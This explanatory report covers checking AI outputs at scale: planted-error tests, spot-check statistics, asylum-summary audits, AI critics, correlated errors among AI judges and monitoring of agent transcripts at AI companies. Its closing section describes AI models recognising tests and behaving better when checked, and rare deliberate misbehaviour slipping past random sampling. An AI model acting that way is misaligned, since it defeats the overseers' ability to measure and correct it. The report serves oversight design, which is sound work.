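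The census's headline rate also depends on what counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the stricter of the two models found errors in 27.8% when told to refute every finding it defensibly could. It found errors in 96.5% when given the same evidence but told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation tools, say neither figure is the true rate. They didn't measure how many of the errors a signing clinician would catch, which they name as the obvious next study.

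The closest evidence they cite on that question is a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the company whose product they tested. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

If the automated reviewer was right about every note, the clinicians noticed only about a quarter of the flawed ones. If the clinicians were right, the automated reviewer raised false alarms on about 19% of the clean notes. Both may well have made some mistakes. Some of the disagreement may also come from different standards, since the census showed that changing the instructions alone can shift such a figure considerably.

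To settle it, someone would first have to define what counts as an error. Several clinicians with no ties to the vendor could then act as blind adjudicators. Using the transcripts, they would judge the notes on which the two methods disagreed, mixed with some that both had passed and some planted false findings. One clinician wouldn't be enough, because clinicians can disagree about what is an error. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement on Gwet's AC1 was only 0.24. Planting known errors in fresh notes would avoid much of this problem, because the right answer would not depend on the clinicians agreeing. Giving those notes to both the clinicians and the automated reviewer would show how much each one misses.

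### People checking an AI agent's work

Checking an output is harder when it comes from a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

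In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked on three tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Many of the errors were small but changed the outcome. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

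The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants judged whether each result was correct.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart of the agent's steps** | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| **Short text linked to screenshots** | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| **Checklist of requirements and assumptions** | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

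People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the original display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, not a meaningful difference with so few people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. Those who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong result were also more confident with it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. If the authority chose between two review screens by asking its staff which one made them feel surer, it could easily pick the worse one.

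The agent made the errors in the last two studies itself, so we don't need to worry that they were planted unrealistically. But the authority still can't work out from these figures how many wrong codes its officials miss, because checking a code against a short answer is much simpler than the checking in those studies.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A claim in the summary is easier to trace if the passages behind it are next to it on the screen. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind. They had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. They compared nine forms of help on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

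The only form that significantly improved people's accuracy was the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without it, a difference that could be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, people who saw them were significantly less accurate than unaided people, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

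The authority's review screen should therefore show the answers behind each claim without telling the official that the AI has rated the claim as supported. But in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people accepted wrong results because they could see supporting evidence. If an AI selects the passages, it may also leave out ones that contradict the claim, so officials need to be able to search the rest of the corpus.

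The benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues ran another round with the same pool of people, now practiced, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. The authority should repeat its planted-error test as its officials gain experience, because help that works at first may later make them less accurate.

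### A second checker and shorter sessions

If two officials each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The second official usually adds less than this because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose each official catches 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and half of the errors are easy. Each official still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%.

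How the authority combines their answers also matters. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote among five or six people was right on 81% of all the sentences, compared with 75% for one person. But a majority vote is a poor way to find errors that most people overlook. If three officials each notice 40% of the errors, a majority will flag 35%, while at least one of the three will flag 78%. The authority should follow up anything that a single official flags and have someone else remove the false alarms.

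Two separate checks also give a rough estimate of sensitivity without planted errors. Suppose the first official finds nine errors, the second finds ten, and six are the same. The second official found six of the first one's nine, a sensitivity of about two thirds, so the ten errors they found suggest a total of about 15. This method overestimates the checkers' sensitivity when some errors are hard for everyone to find. With 100 errors, half easy and half hard as above, each official would find 60, with 45 in common, and the estimate would be 80 errors instead of 100.

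Shorter sessions are an obvious remedy for tiredness, but neither Jain and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared short sessions with long ones. The authority can test this itself by spreading planted errors evenly through the day. If officials catch 21 of 30 in their first hour and 15 of 30 in their third, sensitivity seems to have fallen from 70% to 50%. But the margin of error on that 20-point drop is about 24 points, so the authority would need to combine results from several days before changing anyone's schedule.

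Checkers may also become less careful over months. Fox and colleagues report a warning from a workshop held by the British medicines regulator that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. As an AI improves, its checkers could therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors, and a sensitivity figure from the first month would be too high by the end of the year.

### AI critics

An AI can also read an output and point out possible flaws for a person to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted.

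Later results are more mixed. Jain and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, another OpenAI critic, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also note that, in that study, critics that reported more of the real flaws tended to report more flaws that didn't exist.

A critic can lead the checker to accept false flaws, as may have happened with the clinicians who accepted 45 of 46 findings in the census. It can also draw attention away from errors it doesn't mention. Suppose the official who caught 12 of 20 planted errors unaided gets another 20, and a critic flags 12 of them. The official catches 11 of the flagged errors, but only two of the eight that the critic missed.

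| | Caught unaided | Caught with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **All planted errors** | 12 of 20 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| **Errors the critic flagged** | – | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| **Errors the critic missed** | – | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Overall sensitivity is slightly higher, but the official has almost stopped looking for anything the critic doesn't mention. If most of the real errors are of a kind the critic misses, the official would do better without the critic. Omissions pose this danger because most of the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested could barely detect them.

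An official can check a critic more easily when it makes a specific claim, such as "the summary never mentions paying twice", than when it says "the summary may be incomplete". One of the fact-listing methods in that study named the missing fact. A physician author reviewed ten notes on which this method and the best ordinary judge had reached opposite conclusions. Without knowing which conclusion came from which, the physician sided with the fact-listing method on all ten.

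Jain and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less blindly on an AI's advice if they must decide before seeing it, so the authority could have its officials record their own findings before showing them the critic's. The test should also include some false criticisms of correct outputs, because otherwise an official who accepts everything the critic reports will appear to have excellent judgment.

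## Whether spot checks can oversee AI at scale

Suppose ten of the 20,000 people who answered the bus consultation mention a door that closed on a passenger, and the AI codes all ten answers as "late buses". Officials check 400 random answers and find that the AI miscoded 5% of them. The check estimates the AI's overall error rate to within about two percentage points, and would be just as accurate if 20 million people had answered, but the 400 answers probably include none of the ten about the doors.

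Officials may want a spot check to estimate how often the AI is wrong, or to find particular errors that someone has to act on. Only finding particular errors gets harder as the corpus grows, because the chance of finding any one error equals the share of the corpus that people check.

| | 20,000 answers | 20 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Margin on a 5% error rate, from 400 checks** | ± 2.1 points | ± 2.1 points |
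| **Chance that the 400 include at least one of ten serious errors** | 18% | 0.02% |
| **Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten** | about 5,200 | about 5.2 million |

To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, officials would have to read 99.5% of the answers in either corpus.

The number of serious errors may grow with the corpus, even if the error rate stays the same. At one serious error per 2,000 answers, 20 million answers would contain 10,000. Officials could learn that such errors exist by checking about 6,000 answers, but they would find only about three and leave about 9,997 in place.

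### Trust after a passed partial check

The same problem affects a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much a reader should trust a whole document after some of its claims pass a check. In the paper's model, a document contains either no false claims or a fixed number of them, and the reader initially considers both equally likely. The checker picks claims at random and never misjudges one. The document passes if all the checked claims are true.

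If a document has *n* claims, two of them false, the chance that it passes *b* checks is

*q* = (*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose half the documents contain false claims, and each of those passes with probability *q*. A document without false claims always passes. By Bayes' rule, a document that passed is free of false claims with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*), or 1/(1 + *q*).

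| Claims in the document | Faulty documents that pass 5 checks | Trust after passing 5 checks | Checks needed for trust of .80 | Checks needed for trust of .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | .82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | .64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | .57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | .53 | 40 | 53 |

With 80 claims, five successful checks raise the reader's trust only from .50 to .53. Getting back to .80 takes 40 checks, or half the claims, and the fraction is the same at every document length in the table. The share of all documents that pass rises from 61% with 10 claims to 94% with 80, so a manager who tracked the pass rate would think quality had improved.

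Trust depends heavily on the starting assumption. If past experience suggested that 90% of documents are free of false claims, trust after five checks would be .98 for the short document and .91 for the long one. Nearly all of the .91 would come from past experience, because the checks would raise trust in the long document by only about .01.

Assuming a perfect checker is optimistic. If the checker notices only 60% of the false claims they read, reaching a trust of .80 takes 67 checks instead of 40. Even reading all 80 claims would raise trust only to .86, so it could not reach .90.

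Trust falls much less when the number of errors grows with the document. If a fifth of the claims are false, trust falls from .82 to .76 as the document grows from 10 to 80 claims. A short check is therefore a reasonable way to catch a bad document, but it can't reliably show that a document is good.

Bańka and Chudziak also simulated checks on sets of claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results matched the formula. This match was almost guaranteed, because the simulation used the datasets' own labels as the perfect checker. The experiment doesn't show how many false claims real AI summaries contain, or whether those claims cluster.

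The trust a reader needs depends on the stakes. In the model, a reader should accept a document if trust is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the benefit of accepting a good document and *L* is the harm from accepting a faulty one. The threshold is .80 if the harm is four times the benefit and .90 if it is nine times. An organization that can't do enough checks to reach its threshold can withhold the document or ask the AI for a shorter one. The transport authority's two-page summary makes about forty claims, so officials can check them all.

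### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Since April 2026, British caseworkers deciding asylum claims have been able to use AI-written summaries of claimants' interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted the tool in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary in the pilot before caseworkers could use it, and removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete.

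Specialists have checked far fewer summaries since the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article based partly on the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, puts the number at 203. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Another 0.3% figure, which has attracted more attention, is the estimated share of summaries from April to July that specialists checked. It comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that wants the ministry to suspend the tool.

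The 0.3% is rough because the ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. It comes from dividing the 203 summaries that specialists checked by an estimated 70,000 cases, which may be much too high. Tuckett (2026) notes in the borders inspector's official report, *An inspection of asylum casework*, that the number of cases awaiting an initial decision fell below 50,000 in November 2025. If the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries, specialists checked about 1%.

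If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the failure rate for all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%, whether there were 20,000 or 70,000. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed again. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that the campaigners' lower figure of 15% comes from this second review. Even at 15%, there would be about 3,000 faulty summaries among 20,000, or over 10,000 among 70,000. The sample is large enough to reveal a problem, but nobody can use it to find the people affected.

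All of this depends on how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. The Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which doesn't necessarily mean the sample was random. The 22% figure is too high if specialists looked first at summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and may be too low if they left out the longest transcripts. The ministry could settle this by publishing the selection method along with the number of summaries.

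The campaigners also note that 22% is well above the pilot's 9%. The tool may be doing worse in live use, but the two figures use different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that had missing information. Under the marking rule Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score on that can't make it fail. As written, the rule would let a summary pass even if it omitted a claimant's account of torture.

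The government says caseworkers, not the tool, decide claims. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, says caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks also cover whether they considered every document submitted. The Home Office has since told the magazine WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for information but hasn't confirmed an inspection.

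In the pilot, decisions were of similar quality with and without the summaries. This somewhat supports the government's position, but specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults. Caseworkers now have to catch nearly all of them, and the pilot version of the tool lacked references to the transcript that would help them do so.

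Illingworth sees a contradiction between telling caseworkers to read everything and advertising that they get through each transcript 23 minutes faster. The two may be compatible, since people can read a long transcript faster when they already know what it is about. The Home Office could test whether caseworkers catch mistakes by planting errors in summaries of closed cases and counting how many they notice. It could also show claimants their own summaries, which they don't currently see, because they would spot a missing event sooner than any specialist.

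### What a failed check should trigger

Checking achieves little if nobody acts on bad results. The Home Office also samples 2% of its asylum decisions. By Tuckett's calculation, 54% of the 3,040 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75% that the main decision-making units have missed for over two years. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the checkers' assessments, but some units weren't doing this, and only 38% of the assessments of decisions were satisfactory.

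An organization should therefore decide before a check how it will respond to each possible result. The Home Office grades errors in casework as minor, significant or critical, where a critical error means that the outcome may be unreliable. The same scale would work for AI summaries.

| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| **Minor error** | Correct it and count it |
| **Significant error** | Correct it; look for the same error in similar cases |
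| **Critical error** | Withdraw the summary; reopen any decision made with it; have people check every similar case |
| **More errors than the agreed limit** | Stop using the tool for these cases until a new version passes on a new random sample |

Cases might count as similar if they share an interview language or a prompt version, or if their transcripts are unusually long. The response to a critical error shouldn't depend on the overall error rate, because a low rate doesn't help a claimant who was wrongly refused.

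A spot check that finds one example can also guide a search for others. If an official happens to find one of the ten answers about bus doors, the authority can search the other 19,999 for "door", "trapped" and "stuck", and will probably find most of the rest. But a random check of 400 answers has less than a one in five chance of including any of the ten.

The transport authority needs a rule that rejects bad coding without rejecting good coding. Suppose the agreed limit is a 5% error rate on a code. The authority could check 59 random answers and require all of them to be right, but an AI with a 1% error rate would fail that test 45% of the time. A better rule is to check 208 random answers and allow up to five errors. An AI with a 5% error rate would then pass about one time in twenty, and an AI with a 1% error rate would pass 98% of the time.

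Officials can stop as soon as they find a sixth error, since the coding can no longer pass. At the 22% failure rate reported for the asylum summaries, this would typically take about 27 checks. But accepting the coding early because the first 59 answers were all right would give it two chances to pass, so bad coding would get through more often than the authority intended.

### How little people review at AI companies

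AI companies face a much larger version of this problem because AI agents now do much of their research and programming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one or two per thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50, which is at most 0.0001% of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions reach a person. The companies publish such figures voluntarily and each in its own way, so they don't show which company is more careful.

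Anthropic can't use these 50 transcripts to estimate how often its agents misbehave, because AI monitors chose them and may have missed other harmful activity.

Even a random sample of this size couldn't rule out rare disasters. Suppose people read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong in any of the 2,600. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.12% of transcripts would be bad. The flag rate implies that Anthropic's agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, so there could still be as many as 58,000 to 115,000 bad ones every week.

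A company in this position has to let AI choose most of what people read. To find out how much the monitors miss, it should have people read random transcripts that the monitors passed, which is the elusion test that lawyers use. That test would probably miss rare problems, so the company would need to plant examples of them and count how many the monitors catch.

### Recursive summarization

Another approach is to divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this with novels at OpenAI. A program cut each book into short sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, repeating the process until it had one summary of the whole book. Books with hundreds of thousands of words needed about three rounds of combining.

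People trained the model by writing summaries for some steps and choosing the better of two AI summaries for others. For each step, they needed to read only the text being summarized, not the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

The method makes it easy to trace a claim. Suppose the transport authority has an AI summarize the 20,000 answers in 200 groups of 100, then combine the 200 summaries into ten, and those ten into one. An official who doubts a statement in the final summary reads the ten summaries it came from, then the 20 behind the relevant one, then the 100 answers behind the relevant one of those, for a total of 130 texts instead of 20,000. With twenty times as many answers, the AI would need one more round of combining, and the official would read only 20 more texts.

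However, tracing doesn't find omissions, and recursive summarization can make them worse. The 600 people who pay twice because they change buses make up about three answers in each group of 100. In any one group, it would be reasonable to leave out a complaint that three people made. An official who checked all 200 group summaries might approve every one, even though the final summary would then omit a complaint that 600 people made. The authority can reduce this risk by having each group summary include a count of every complaint, however rare, and adding up the counts at each step.

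The 2021 experiment's results fit this worry. The summaries contained important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context, and only about 5% matched the quality of human ones. Current models write far better summaries and can often read a whole book at once. They could still drop a point that is rare in every group, because whether a summary keeps such a point depends on how the work is divided as well as on the model.

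### AI reviewers and shared errors

An AI reviewer can read the whole corpus and point people to likely mistakes. Suppose it flags 400 of the 20,000 bus answers, including eight of the ten about doors. Officials who read the flagged answers can find all eight, while a random sample of 400 would contain an average of 0.2 of the ten.

AI reviewers can handle the volume. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers under full review for AAAI-26, an AI conference, in less than a day.

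*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which authors and conference reviewers preferred the AI's reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. Their preference is weak evidence of how much the AI missed, since readers of a review can't easily tell which flaws it left out.

People who supervise an AI reviewer may also stop forming their own opinions. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people supervised an AI's critique of one paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working without the critique, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on a single paper can't establish that the critique narrowed the range of ratings, but if it did, an editor would no longer see the disagreement that might have prompted a closer look.

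The greater danger is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLMs judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, then compared their errors. They summarize the overlap as an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. They made ten judges by giving each of five small models two kinds of prompt. The correlation between these judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

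GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. If each judge is right 92% of the time, this correlation means that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Using a reviewer from a different company than the coder therefore provides little protection.

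Adding weaker models to the three strong ones made the errors more independent, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right slightly less often (91.5%) than a vote of the strong models alone (93.3%). Independence helps only if the added models are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both accuracy and shared errors.

Other studies also found that AI models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of AI judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

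When an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks, an authority can greatly underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose the AI miscodes 1,000 of the 20,000 answers. The reviewer makes the same mistake on half of these, so it misses them, and it catches 90% of the other 500, or 450. If it also caught 90% of planted errors, the authority would assume that it had caught 90% of all errors. The authority would then estimate that there were 500 errors in total and that 50 remain, when 550 actually do.

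People can discover this by blind-coding a random 400 of the answers the reviewer passed. About 11 would be wrong, which suggests roughly 540 errors among all the answers it passed. The AI reviewer is still worth having because it found 450 errors that the officials would otherwise have had to look for themselves, but people can't use it to measure how many errors it missed.

### Model updates

A passed check applies only to the version of the system that produced the checked outputs. A new model, a reworded prompt or a change in how the software splits the texts can introduce new errors. The Home Office's pilot evaluation recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout and a full evaluation after it, partly because the tools would change.

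After each update, the authority can run the old and new versions on the same answers and check where they differ, rather than start again. Suppose a new version changes the hardship code on 600 of the 20,000 answers. Officials blind-code a random 150 of these and find the new version worse on 90 and better on 60. Across all 600, that means about 120 more errors, which raises the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The authority still needs its original blind-coded sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the comparison misses mistakes that both versions make.

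If the supplier can change the model without notice, the authority should also rerun a fixed set of answers before each new batch. Many models code some answers differently from one run to the next, so the authority needs to know how many codes change between two runs of the same version. An unexpected jump above that number would be a reason to stop and draw a new sample.

### Systems that behave differently when they expect a check

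Sampling also assumes that the AI treats checked and unchecked texts alike. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models can increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior accordingly. If a system did this, it would perform better on a test than in its ordinary work, however large the test.

For a fixed corpus, the authority can have the AI code all 20,000 answers and save the results before drawing the random sample. The AI can't take more care over the sampled answers, because nobody has chosen them yet. This is safer than sending the AI a separate file of test answers, which may look different from the real ones.

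Drawing the sample afterward doesn't help if a system behaves well throughout a trial and differently later, so checks have to continue during ordinary use. Sampling afterward also works less well for agents that take actions, because the check may come too late to prevent harm. If a system misbehaved deliberately but very rarely, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, just as it would probably miss the ten answers about bus doors.
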